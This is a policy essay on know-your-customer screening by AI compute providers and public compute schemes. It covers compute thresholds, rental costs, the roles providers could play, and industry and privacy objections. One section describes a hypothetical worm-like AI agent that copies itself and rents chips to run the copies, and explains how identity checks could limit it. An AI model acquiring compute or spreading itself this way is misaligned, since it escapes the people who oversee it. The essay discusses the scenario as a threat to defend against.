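# Screening the customers of subsidised and traded computing power as an AI safety measure

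## How computing power is sold, subsidised and traded, and what screening a customer means

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications a chip performs, or in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour. Few organisations own enough AI chips to train a large model, and many of the others rent them from a compute provider. A compute provider is any organisation that gives others access to AI chips it operates, whether a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or a public supercomputing centre.

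Screening means that the provider finds out who its customers are and what they do with the chips, in the hope of deterring dangerous training or catching it early. The idea comes from banking, where a know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies who a customer is and who ultimately owns or controls it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted it to AI chips for two purposes. The first was to close a gap in US export controls, which restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips over the internet. The second was to protect public safety by letting governments know who was building models powerful enough to cause serious harm, at home as well as abroad. One check can serve both purposes, but they direct attention to different customers. Export-control officers look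 at a customer's nationality and its ties to a foreign military. Safety depends on what the customer trains, so an American start-up whose paperwork is in order may need as much scrutiny as any other customer.

### Training, inference and linked chips

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training as the model learns from data. The chips run a batch of examples through the model, calculate how to change each parameter to reduce the error, make the changes, and repeat the process with the next batch. Developers then usually refine the model on smaller sets of data, a step that includes fine-tuning. Inference is the later use of the trained model to answer a question or make a prediction.

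A large training run is too much work for one chip, so developers give each chip a share of the data or a slice of the model. The chips must exchange results at every step and sit idle while they wait, so fast links between chips matter nearly as much as the chips themselves. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* that training large systems with current technology required chips in one physical place, and that the clusters (groups of linked computers) behind the most advanced models had thousands to tens of thousands of chips. Inference needs fewer tightly linked chips. Each request is independent, so a modest group of chips can hold one copy of the model, and the operator adds copies as demand grows.

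Training does not always need so many chips. Researchers in London trained RETFound, a model that diagnoses eye disease from scans, on 8 to 16 chips in a month, using at most 12,000 chip-hours (DSIT, 2025). DSIT, the UK government's science and technology department, also forecasts that inference will grow from 16% of UK compute demand in 2023 to between 57% and 71% in 2035. A customer who rents many chips is therefore increasingly likely to be serving a model to users rather than training one.

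### From operations to chip-hours and dollars

Proposals and laws usually state their limits in operations, while providers bill in chip-hours, so it helps to have a conversion. Nvidia's H100, a widely rented AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak in a number format common in training. No training run keeps every chip fully busy. At 40% utilisation, a reasonable working figure, the chip delivers

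10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour.

At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, and 10^26 take about 70 million. A single chip would need some 800 years for the smaller job, which is the most obvious reason to use thousands of chips.

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for renting an H100 in mid-October 2026. An index of actual transactions at specialist AI clouds stood at $2.74 per chip-hour, and the median advertised rate across 36 listings was $3.53. The lower figure looks sound because Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, lists an H100 at $2.73 an hour on 8 October.

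| Operations | H100 chip-hours | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Cost at $2.74 an hour | Cost at $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 70,000 | 32 | $190,000 | $245,000 |
| 10^25 | 7 million | 3,200 | $19 million | $24.5 million |
| 10^26 | 70 million | 32,000 | $190 million | $245 million |

The first row, included for scale, suggests that a small company could afford the chip time to train a model with 10^23 operations. DSIT counts 165 models released in 2024 that took more than that to train, compared with 30 in 2022.

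These numbers are rough. The 7 million chip-hours would rise to 9.3 million at 30% utilisation and fall to 5.6 million at 50%. Prices vary even more. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s renting for as little as $1.38 an hour on marketplaces and small clouds and as much as $12.29 on demand at the largest clouds. At those rates, 10^25 operations would cost between $10 million and $85 million, though a buyer on that scale is unlikely to pay the list price. Newer chips perform more operations an hour and cost more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, in a week when the H100's price also rose. The table also covers only a single training run, without the trial runs and revisions that Egan and Heim estimate can bring a project's total compute to between two and four times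 that of the training run.

### Ways to get chip time without owning chips

An H100 costs up to £36,000 to buy, according to DSIT, so the 3,200 chips in the table's middle row could cost about £115 million before the cost of a building, a network or electricity. Some of the largest developers run their own data centres or have close partnerships with a cloud company. Checks on outside customers cover these developers only if the rules treat a company's own AI team as a customer. Everyone else can get chip time in several ways, which differ in how many parties stand between the machine and its user.

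**Negotiated contracts** cover large orders, which go through a sales team. Egan and Heim point out that purchases in the tens of millions of dollars are seldom made instantly online, because chips are scarce enough that buyers must book ahead, and a developer wants one large linked cluster rather than scattered machines. The provider therefore knows which company is signing, how many chips it wants, how it wants them connected and for how long. It has probably checked the customer's finances too, if only to make sure it will be paid. The provider knows its customer best on this route, as long as the company signing the contract is also the one using the chips.

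In self-service rental, a customer opens an account and starts a machine. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises chips by the hour with no contract, a one-hour minimum and a set-up time of about 90 seconds. The provider has the information the customer typed in, payment details and the internet addresses the customer connects from. Heim and colleagues note that customers can fake much of this. The provider therefore may not know who is behind the account.

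Resellers rent capacity in bulk and rent it out again in smaller pieces. The data centre operator then records only the reseller as its customer, and only the reseller deals with the end user. If the end user sublets in turn, even the reseller no longer knows who is running what.

A **compute marketplace** matches buyers of chip time with many independent owners or resellers. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which explains how the research firm tracks rental prices, treats marketplaces as one source of supply alongside the giant "hyperscale" clouds, the newer AI-only companies known as neoclouds, and aggregators that route buyers to other sellers. The platform holds the buyer's account but does not operate the machine, and the machine's owner may see only a job arriving through the platform. Sign-up requirements for buyers vary between marketplaces.

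Financial exchanges want to let companies fix the price of computing power in advance, much as airlines do with fuel. CME Group, the Chicago exchange operator, announced futures on H100 and B200 chip rentals in August 2026. Each contract equals one month's rental cost of one chip and follows a published price index; the exchange does not trade the hardware, according to *两款算力期货，10月5日挂牌* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese financial news report. CME had planned to start on 5 October. In late October, exchanges were still preparing to launch while the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), weighed more than 100 responses to its request for views, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, has complained that the prediction market Kalshi already offers a similar product, according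 to *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026).

For screening, the design of a futures contract matters more than its launch date. A future that tracks an index pays out according to a price and gives the holder no access to chips. The exchange and the broker know who holds it, and a holder who wants computing power must still rent it from a provider, who can check them then. A contract that delivered actual chip time could be resold several times before anyone used it, and the provider would first deal with the end user on the day of delivery.

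Governments and public bodies also provide subsidised compute, which is computing time given away or sold below the market price. The UK's AI Research Resource, for example, serves researchers, smaller companies and projects of public importance, on the argument that commercial prices exclude them. DSIT reports that demand for one publicly funded cluster exceeded its capacity by 350% in a year. A body with that many applicants has to choose among them, so it normally learns the lead researcher's name, the institution and the purpose of the project before it grants anything. It may know less about the students and collaborators who later log in.

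With a voucher or credit, a public body pays and a commercial provider supplies the chips. The issuer knows who received the voucher and why, and the provider can see that the account is funded and how many chips it uses. Unless they share this information, neither can tell whether the use fits the purpose.

### What a provider does when it screens

"Screening" covers four separate acts, and a provider can carry out any of them while neglecting the rest.

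The simplest form of screening is to identify the customer. Egan and Heim suggest that the provider collect a company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number, and check them against government registries. Most companies already have these papers because their banks require them.

Finding the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a company even if someone else is named on the account, goes a step further. The US Treasury rule that Egan and Heim borrow counts anyone who has substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. A provider that has checked the passport of a shell company's only director has correctly identified its customer but may still not know whose money is paying for the chips.

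The provider also asks what the customer wants the chips for and, if the customer plans to sublet them, to whom. Asking is easy, but Egan and Heim concede that the answer is hard to verify, partly because cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' data and some sell services that make looking technically impossible. Even so, the provider can compare the stated purpose with the customer's later activity.

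That comparison requires workload verification, which means finding out what a customer's chips are doing, for example large-scale training or inference. Heim and colleagues divide the task by how much the provider has to inspect. Billing records give the type and number of chips and the hours they ran, which is enough to calculate the total compute available to the customer. Power consumption and the traffic between machines offer clues to whether the job is training or inference. The provider generally cannot learn which data the customer is training on, or what the model is for, without seeing the customer's code and data.

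Banks do versions of most of this under anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which require them to identify customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. Those rules also set out what happens after a bank finds something suspicious. Screening alone doesn't determine whether a compute provider that finds something odd should keep a record, tell the government or cut the customer off, so a scheme also needs rules for how to respond.

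To avoid screening every small customer, proposed schemes set a compute threshold above which a duty to check, record or report applies. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount of compute used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. Because providers bill by the hour, they can keep a running count of each customer's use without inspecting the work itself. Egan and Heim would have providers set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and stop access at 100% for anyone who had not passed the checks. The count covers everything a customer does with that provider, so no single training run there can have used more than the total. A customer could therefore reach the threshold by training twenty small models instead of one large one.

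Structuring means breaking one large purchase or job into smaller ones so that none reaches a threshold. The word comes from US banking, where customers began splitting transactions once banks had to report those above $10,000 in a day. A developer could do the same with compute by spreading a project over several accounts or providers, so that each handled only an unremarkable fraction of it.

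## The case for screening compute customers

The people who proposed screening knew that a customer could split its purchases to avoid the checks. They still thought the checks worthwhile because few organisations can pay for the largest training runs, and their chip suppliers have to plan for each run in advance.

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to legally require commercial compute providers to screen their customers. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023), wanted the British government to attach conditions to the compute it was planning to give researchers. Heim worked on both documents, and both assume that the amount of compute used to train a model is a fair early sign of how capable, and so how dangerous, it may be.

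### A duty on commercial providers

Governments learn about large training runs mainly from the companies running them. Heim and colleagues doubt that these reports will stay reliable, since developers have growing reasons to hide their results. A compute provider has its own record of the same activity. Each provider also tends to serve several developers, so a regulator could reach many AI companies by supervising a few cloud companies. Airlines already do a similar job for governments when they verify passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some.

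Egan and Heim expected their starting threshold, roughly the number of operations used to train GPT-4, to cover only a handful of models. They put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million. Officials would review the threshold regularly. They might need to lower it if better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and they could raise it if society became better at coping with powerful models.

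Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would check the company's papers and its stated purpose. It would also check the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner and key manager.

After that, the provider would keep watching for warning signs. A customer might buy far more compute than its stated project should need, or its usage might look like training when it had said it would only run a finished model.

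The warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold give the provider time to finish its checks before it has to cut the customer off. Suppose the threshold were 10^26 operations and a customer ran 32,000 H100s around the clock at 40% utilisation. It would pass the first warning after about 45 days and the second after 72, and it would reach the threshold on day 90. The provider would therefore have six weeks from the first warning. A customer of that size would normally have stated its needs in a contract, so the provider could check it before supplying any chips. The running count matters more for a customer that starts small and keeps adding chips.

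The government would also describe "high-risk" customers for providers to report. Most of the signs that Egan and Heim list come from export control. They include being on a US sanctions list, having a board with significant ties to a country of concern, and sending large amounts of data to such a country. Only unclear sources of money and requests for far more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models would help much with domestic safety. A well-funded American company planning a reckless training run of the usual size would show none of the listed signs.

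Their answer is that officials can attach other rules to the identity check. Seven leading US AI companies had by then made voluntary promises on safety and security. If the government turned those promises into law, a provider could ask for confirmation that the customer was complying before releasing the chips. Without such rules, officials would learn from screening who was training a large model but would have no standard to hold the developer to. The safety case for screening is therefore stronger as part of a wider set of rules on AI development than on its own.

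Egan and Heim would give the government power to order a provider to pause or end a customer's access, and to penalise providers that deliberately break the rules. They also suggest rewards for employees who report violations, and spot checks by government investigators. Spot checks are practical only if there are few customers to investigate.

### Why rented chips are easier to control

A company that exports a chip cannot take it back or see what the buyer does with it. A few chips may be harmless, but a buyer can accumulate them. A customer who rents chips can use them only for a time, and the provider can end that access at any moment. Heim and Egan (2023) compare exporting and renting in more detail in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, which they submitted to the US Commerce Department two months after their original proposal. The table condenses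 their comparison.

| What a government may want to control | Exported chips | Rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries get access | Only at the first sale | Yes, if providers check their users well enough |
| Who uses the chips | Only at the first sale | Yes, through continuing identity checks |
| What they use them for | No | Partly, because the volume of use suggests the scale of the project |
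| Changes to the rules later on | No | Yes, at any time |

Egan and Heim drew up this comparison for export control, and it led them to oppose a blanket ban on Chinese customers. A bill in Congress in July 2023 would have barred users in China from reaching controlled chips through the cloud. They expected such a ban to push those users towards Chinese suppliers or other countries' clouds, where US officials would not see their activity.

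For safety, the last row of the table matters most. Nobody can be sure in advance which kinds of training will prove dangerous. A government that finds out late can still change the terms on which providers rent out chips, but it has little control over chips that developers already own. Cutting off access stops a training run, but it doesn't stop a customer from using a finished model already copied to another machine. The government also has this power only as long as developers keep renting, which is one reason Heim and Egan want the rules to disturb ordinary business as little as possible.

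### Why so few customers would be affected

Egan and Heim expect most customers to use far less compute than the threshold, a few developers of the most advanced models to exceed it from the outset, and almost nobody to fall in between. If they are right, the exact threshold does not matter much, and ordinary customers would seldom trigger the warnings at 50% and 80%.

In the later submission, Heim and Egan calculated that a run of 10^26 operations in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s and cost at least $350 million, at $5 per chip-hour. They counted fewer than a dozen organisations that trained at that scale. A customer who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider anyway. Heim and Egan therefore did not expect compliance to cost nearly as much as the $56.7 billion that US and Canadian financial institutions, which have to check every customer, spent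 on fighting financial crime in 2022.

They also considered the objection that providers already investigate anyone who places an order of this size. They replied that some companies do only what the law strictly requires, and that a common duty would give the government consistent reports from every provider.

The price of a run that size has since fallen to about $190 million. Nearly everyone is still unable to afford that, so the argument holds for now at 10^26 operations. It is weaker in the long run, because Egan and Heim expected developers' training compute to double every six to twelve months, which would bring more of them over the threshold. Officials could raise the threshold to keep the number of customers above it small, but if algorithms also improve, they would need to lower it to keep catching models of the same capability.

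A simple running total of compute also counts inference, so a company that serves a popular model to millions of people could reach 10^26 operations without training anything. Egan and Heim left large-scale inference out of their first proposal. If inference makes up most of the demand for compute in future, as DSIT forecasts for the UK, a running total will cover many customers who are not training large models, and providers will have to find out which ones are.

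### Four roles for a provider

In 2024 Egan, Heim and six other researchers described a bigger job for compute providers, who would act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

As a securer, the provider protects its customers' models from theft and sabotage. Someone who steals a model's parameters gets the result of the training run without renting the chips to train it, so customer checks would not catch them. Heim and colleagues thought that a security-conscious provider and a careful customer could together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. Customers benefit from this role, which may make them more willing to accept the provider's other roles.

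As a record keeper, a compute provider stores information about who used its chips and how much. Providers already collect most of this information for billing. Officials could follow trends from anonymous totals, and after an accident investigators could trace a model back to the people who trained it. The provider could keep the detailed records confidential until a regulator or court had legal grounds to see them. This role demands the least of providers because they do not have to analyse anything.

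A provider acting as a verifier checks whether what its customers say is true. Suppose the law requires developers to notify a regulator before any training run above a certain size. A customer rents enough chips for such a run but says it is training several small models. The provider compares this claim with the customer's usage and reports any mismatch to the regulator. Heim and colleagues liken the arrangement to selective tax audits, with occasional checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the riskiest. They thought providers could probably tell large-scale training from inference using technical data they already had.

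As an enforcer, the provider can refuse to start a large run until the customer proves it has notified the government, slow a job down during an inquiry, or close the account. Cloud companies routinely close accounts. Singling out one model on a customer's machines is much harder, and Heim and colleagues judged it impossible in 2024 without looking at the customer's code or data.

Providers could also write safety conditions into their terms of service, which would need no legislation. A provider that did so alone might lose customers to a less demanding rival.

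The paper also addresses a gap in the official rules of the time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained very large models. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to record and validate American customers too, as Egan and Heim's scheme would have done, once those customers used compute on the scale of the most advanced models. They also insisted that a technology company could not escape these requirements by calling its own AI team's work "internal", a question Egan and Heim had left for further research.

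The authors describe the scheme as a model for debate, not a finished policy, and note that listed authors do not necessarily agree with every claim. They also think its success would depend on several countries adopting it, since developers could otherwise move to wherever oversight was weakest.

### Conditions on subsidised compute

In 2023 an independent panel reviewed Britain's need for computing power and recommended that the government build the AI Research Resource. Whittlestone and colleagues supported the plan but thought the panel had missed an opportunity, because its long report had only one short paragraph on the new risks of compute-intensive AI and made no recommendations about them. Whittlestone's group proposed tiered access, under which projects that wanted more compute would have to show they would use it responsibly or submit to outside review.

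A government that gives away chip time can set the terms, as it does with research grants. It can write those terms into its agreement with each user without waiting for a new law. Egan and Heim's scheme would take longer to set up, because it would need at least a presidential order and a new enforcement unit before any provider had to check its customers.

The government has to choose among applicants anyway, so Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Future of Compute Review*, argued to the British panel that responsible practice should count alongside scientific merit.

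The process needed to screen customers already exists. In the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, a call for projects on one of the public supercomputers, applicants answered 17 questions and an independent panel of AI researchers judged the proposals. Adding a screening question to the form would take very little effort. Judging the answers might take more, because a panel chosen for its knowledge of AI may not know whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

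The fullest account of how the tiers might work comes from the United States, where a task force was designing a similar public scheme, the National AI Research Resource. In *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) proposed light conditions for small projects. Researchers would describe their plans and sign a code of conduct, and the scheme would make spot checks on whether they used the compute as described.

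Large projects would go through a longer review. They would have to follow the risk guidelines of NIST, the US standards agency, and accept policies on publishing and using the model. The scheme could also require an outside audit or a red-team exercise, in which testers try to make the model fail or cause harm. Another option is to let a few dozen researchers try the model early and pay them for the flaws they find.

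Heim and Anderljung would sort projects by the amount of compute they use rather than by their stated purpose, which they consider a poor guide to the danger. For example, somebody could use an AI tool for discovering drugs to design toxic substances. General-purpose models are even harder to predict. They would still consider stricter rules for sensitive fields such as health care. They would also set different thresholds for different kinds of model, because the best protein-folding systems need much less compute than the best language models.

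That flexibility fills a gap in the commercial scheme. Egan and Heim accept that some smaller models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons, and that a threshold low enough to catch them would overwhelm officials with information. Reviewers in a public scheme receive a written proposal for every project, however small, so they have a chance to notice a dangerous one.

However, public schemes probably have little influence over the largest developers, who can buy the compute they need. A training run of 10^25 operations takes almost 600 times as many chip-hours as the London researchers used to train their eye-disease model. Besides tiered access, Whittlestone and colleagues wanted AI companies to report very large training runs, and possibly one day to apply for a licence, beginning with a voluntary trial. They also wanted to make commercial providers check the identity of customers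 who used very large amounts of compute for AI development, and expected this to affect only "a handful of customers".

The last step in the argument is that a public scheme could set a norm for commercial sellers. Heim and Anderljung hoped that the American scheme would help write the guidelines for responsible AI research and enforce them on its own users. Sellers could then copy a procedure that was known to work, and legislators could cite it. This step is the weakest because a company loses a sale when it turns a customer away, whereas a public body with far more applicants than chips can do so without losing anything.

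Ho and King (2022) separately reached a similar view in *Feedback on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Task Force’s Interim Report*, a response from Stanford University in which they also recommended a tiered model for reviewing proposals and their ethics.

### Microsoft's proposal

Microsoft, which runs one of the largest clouds, supported customer checks before Egan and Heim published their scheme. It set out its position on 25 May in *Governing AI* (2023). According to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023), the company wanted know-your-customer rules for developers of advanced AI, modelled on those for banks. It also wanted the government to license the most capable models and the data centres that train and run them. In September its president, Smith (2023), told the US Senate that the law should require AI developers to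 know "their customer, their cloud, and their content".

These duties fall mainly on the developer of a model, who would have to know who was using it. Egan and Heim wanted the owner of the chips to know who was renting them. The two duties overlap in a company such as Microsoft, which sells access to both models and chips, but support for identifying a model's users does not guarantee support for identifying those who rent chips.

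Egan and Heim nevertheless counted Microsoft as an ally and hoped it would help persuade other governments. They also warned that officials would need outside experts to avoid regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. That concern seems fair, since a company of Microsoft's size can afford licences and identity checks more easily than a small competitor.

### An AI agent as the customer

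Some of the same authors thought that checks might stop an AI system from renting compute for itself. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, for example by using websites and running programs. Egan and Heim imagine an agent that spreads by copying itself, as a computer worm does, and looks for more compute to run the copies. They want providers to make sure that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. An agent with some money could fill in a sign-up form, but would find it harder to supply incorporation papers and the identity number of a human owner. Heim and colleagues also give a worm-like AI system as an example of what a provider might have to shut down.

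However, an AI agent running copies of itself would need chips only for inference, so it could stay far below the threshold for Egan and Heim's full checks. Their point is therefore a stronger argument for a basic identity check on everyone who rents AI chips than for those full checks.

A 2021 order by President Trump told the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify the identity of people opening accounts, as a measure against hacking. Egan and Heim proposed using this light check for all customers and adding the full investigation for those above the threshold. Even a universal check would be of little use against an AI agent whose human accomplice opened the account.

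### How the authors' views have developed

In October 2023, Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold for full checks at the level of GPT-4. By December they backed the threshold of 10^26 operations in President Biden's order, which they believed was well above GPT-4's level. They explained that the higher threshold would exempt existing models but cover the next generation.

They partly made up for this by asking for some monitoring below the threshold. Every six months, cloud companies would report to the Commerce Department the total compute contracted by customers in each region. A sudden rise in small orders from China might show that developers there were splitting up their work, or renting chips for minor jobs to free their own for training. This monitoring was again meant for export control, and regional totals would not reveal a dangerous project inside the United States.

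In their 2022 submission, *Future of compute review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues recommended that the British government monitor and govern AI development in tiers according to the compute involved. Its listed co-authors included Jack Clark and Jared Mueller of Anthropic. Avin, Heim, Anderljung and their OpenAI co-author Girish Sastry later contributed to a much longer report, which explored 12 ways to use compute in governing AI. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, stresses that the report's contributors did not regard compute governance as a silver bullet and also discussed its risks.

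*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, proposing a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" with which governments could halt all training above a set limit. Customer checks are one of its eleven mechanisms. Others include hardware that stops working after a certain number of operations and a global register of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues group the mechanisms into technical, traceability and regulatory measures, and they think the whole system would probably collapse if governments left out any of the three groups.

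## The case against screening, and the proposal to control hardware instead

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that might help hackers. Much of the case against screening comes from comments the companies and their trade associations sent in reply.

According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), officials proposed know-your-customer checks to keep foreign hackers off American servers, stop Chinese companies from renting chips they could not buy, and police the wider dangers of advanced AI. Most of the objections concern hacking. A hacker may need only a cheap server for an afternoon, while the developer of a large model needs thousands of chips for months, so some of the objections are much weaker when applied to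 checks on large training runs.

### Honest customers pay and determined ones get through

A rule about foreign customers requires a provider to check every customer, because it cannot otherwise tell which ones are foreign. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, feared that the wording would even cover blogging platforms and online photo storage. The Commerce Department's low estimate was that the rule would affect 25 companies, but the coalition pointed to a census category with more than 17,000.

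The opponents also expect each check to be expensive. The Commerce Department estimated that one would take 20 minutes and cost $39, but the coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 and at least a month on each review. One of its members thought a small company would need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a system. Because fines could reach $250,000 per violation, a cautious provider would probably check more than the law required.

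The people the government most wants to find will lie about who they are. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists stolen payment details, networks of shell companies, and verified accounts bought on the black market as ways to evade identity checks. Several experts told NSTAC (2023), a committee of industry executives that advises the US president on telecommunications security, that state-backed hackers were the most likely to pass as Americans and could also break into an honest customer's machines and use those. Some of the experts added that identity checks would increase the demand for stolen identities.

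If all this is right, screening is expensive and catches few of the people it is meant to catch. It might also make matters worse by taking money from the teams that watch for suspicious behaviour. Many commenters wanted Commerce to rely on that kind of monitoring instead, through what the proposal called abuse deterrence programmes. The Institute for Security and Technology, which is not an industry body, also saw potential in these programmes (*IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation*, 2024).

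The evidence against screening is thinner than the number of filings suggests. Several filings cite NSTAC's conclusion that identity checks would be unlikely to reduce abuse. But Amazon's security chief and Broadcom's chief executive wrote the NSTAC report with help from Amazon's public policy staff, according to The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan*. Amazon replied that its security chief had acted as a member of the committee, which approved the recommendations unanimously. Still, a trade association that cites the report is partly citing its own industry. NSTAC also found no data for comparing cloud companies with banks, and one government official told it they had no data on whether the checks would help. Nobody had shown whether screening would work.

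A senior Biden administration official told The Record that responsible companies in most industries know who their customers are. Supporters of screening for AI safety have a better answer, which is that it would apply only above a high compute threshold. A $4,500 review adds little to the cost of a $190 million training run, and nobody can pay for such a run with a stolen credit card. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition partly accepts this point, since it asked Commerce to consider a service's computing power when judging its risk. Behavioural monitoring is a poor substitute for screening here, because someone training a dangerous model attacks nobody during training, and the job may look much like any other.

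A threshold does not solve the problem of shell companies. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports that the Chinese company Megaspeed made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia's AI chips, some of which may have gone to China. These deals were purchases and the concern was export control, but they suggest that a seller can be unsure where its chips will end up even when the customer is very large. The high threshold therefore answers most of the objection about cost but only part of the objection about evasion.

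Providers also objected to the duty to report AI training. In a joint letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), eleven trade associations protested that cloud companies did not readily have the details they would have to report, such as how a customer trained its model. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on what customers told them. The objection is fair when providers are asked for a technical description of a customer's work, but it does not apply to a running total of chip-hours.

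### Customers who move abroad

The 2024 proposal would have applied to American providers and their resellers. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), a law firm's briefing, noted that US allies had announced no similar rules. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote that foreign providers generally did not verify identity. A foreign rival could therefore rent out similar chips with less paperwork, and perhaps more cheaply, since it would not pay for checks. Customers who dislike revealing their owners would have a reason to switch.

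Amazon warned that the rule could drive customers to foreign clouds or to less secure machines on their own premises, as Friedman (2024) reported in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*. American officials would then know less about those customers and could no longer order a provider to cut them off. Voci worried about Chinese cloud companies, which the Chamber accused of selling below cost in emerging markets.

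Allison and Triolo thought officials could reply that the reporting rule would at first affect only a handful of foreign companies. They also said Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about two-thirds of the world cloud market. A customer who needed tens of thousands of linked chips would have had few other suppliers in 2024.

Customers have since shown that they will cross borders for compute. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, reports that Chinese companies dominate the market for renting advanced American chips in South-East Asia. This is weaker evidence against customer checks than it looks, because US export controls had stopped these companies from buying the chips at home. A check only requires customers to provide identity documents, so a company with nothing to hide has much less reason to move.

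The US government can also regulate foreign data centres because they need American chips. In November 2026 it issued a rule meant to stop companies from getting round export controls by renting computing power, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. To comply, data centres must investigate who owns their customers. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and Mustaffa's *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026) reports that the rule may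 threaten projects that depend on Chinese demand.

So the argument that customers will go abroad is weaker than it was in 2024, at least while the best chips are American. But the rule is based on where a company has its headquarters, so a data centre in Johor could comply and still rent chips to a reckless developer from London or San Francisco. To serve safety, the government would have to ask about the size and purpose of the training run as part of the same licence.

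The argument hardly touches public schemes. Few researchers would give up free chip time at home to pay for it abroad.

### Records that attract thieves and governments

Civil-liberties groups object to the records that screening would create. The US Commerce Department's proposal would have made providers collect foreign customers' names, home addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and keep them for years. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) warns that hackers would try to steal these records and governments would order companies to hand them over. The initiative, whose members include technology companies and human-rights groups, also saw a conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which forbids certain online services to give customer records to the US government without legal process. Commerce had not explained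 how a provider could obey both the proposal and the Act.

CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) also warns that foreign governments might demand the files that resellers in their countries would hold on customers. Those governments could also copy the rule and use it against dissidents and journalists. At least one expert told NSTAC that people under authoritarian governments might stop using American services for fear that their security police would find out.

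Keeping records of customers' computing use also creates a security risk. According to Allison and Triolo, a report on a training run would have included its expected computing power, its start and end dates, and the customer's history of security breaches. A spy who obtained these reports would know which companies had models worth stealing and which had trouble protecting them. A group of French experts warned President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets.

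A high threshold again removes much of the problem, because a journalist who needs an anonymous server does not train models with 10^26 operations. The few customers who do are mostly companies with lawyers. Keeping the detailed records with the provider, as Heim and colleagues suggest, would reduce the risk further. Microsoft took a middle position, accepting targeted checks but wanting providers to collect less data, as Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*.

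Allison and Triolo suggest that foreign customers who develop AI report to their own governments instead, and that governments share selected information on agreed terms. The cloud company would only confirm that the developer had filed its report. This would keep most sensitive details out of American hands, but it would need an agreement among governments that does not yet exist.

The privacy objection remains strong against the light identity check that Egan and Heim wanted for every customer, because it requires keeping a file on everybody. That check is also their best defence against an AI agent that rents chips for itself, so supporters have to decide how much they value this protection.

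### Small firms and academics

The cost of checking a customer depends little on how much the customer buys. The London researchers who trained the eye-disease model used at most 12,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $33,000 at the October 2026 hourly price of an H100. A check costing between $500 and $4,500 would add 1.5% to 14% to that. The quickest bank reviews in the coalition's survey took 31 days, about as long as the training.

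Voci argues that small providers lack the staff for a compliance programme and already struggle to afford protection against fraud. If they stop renting out chips, their customers will have to use the largest clouds, which can afford the checks.

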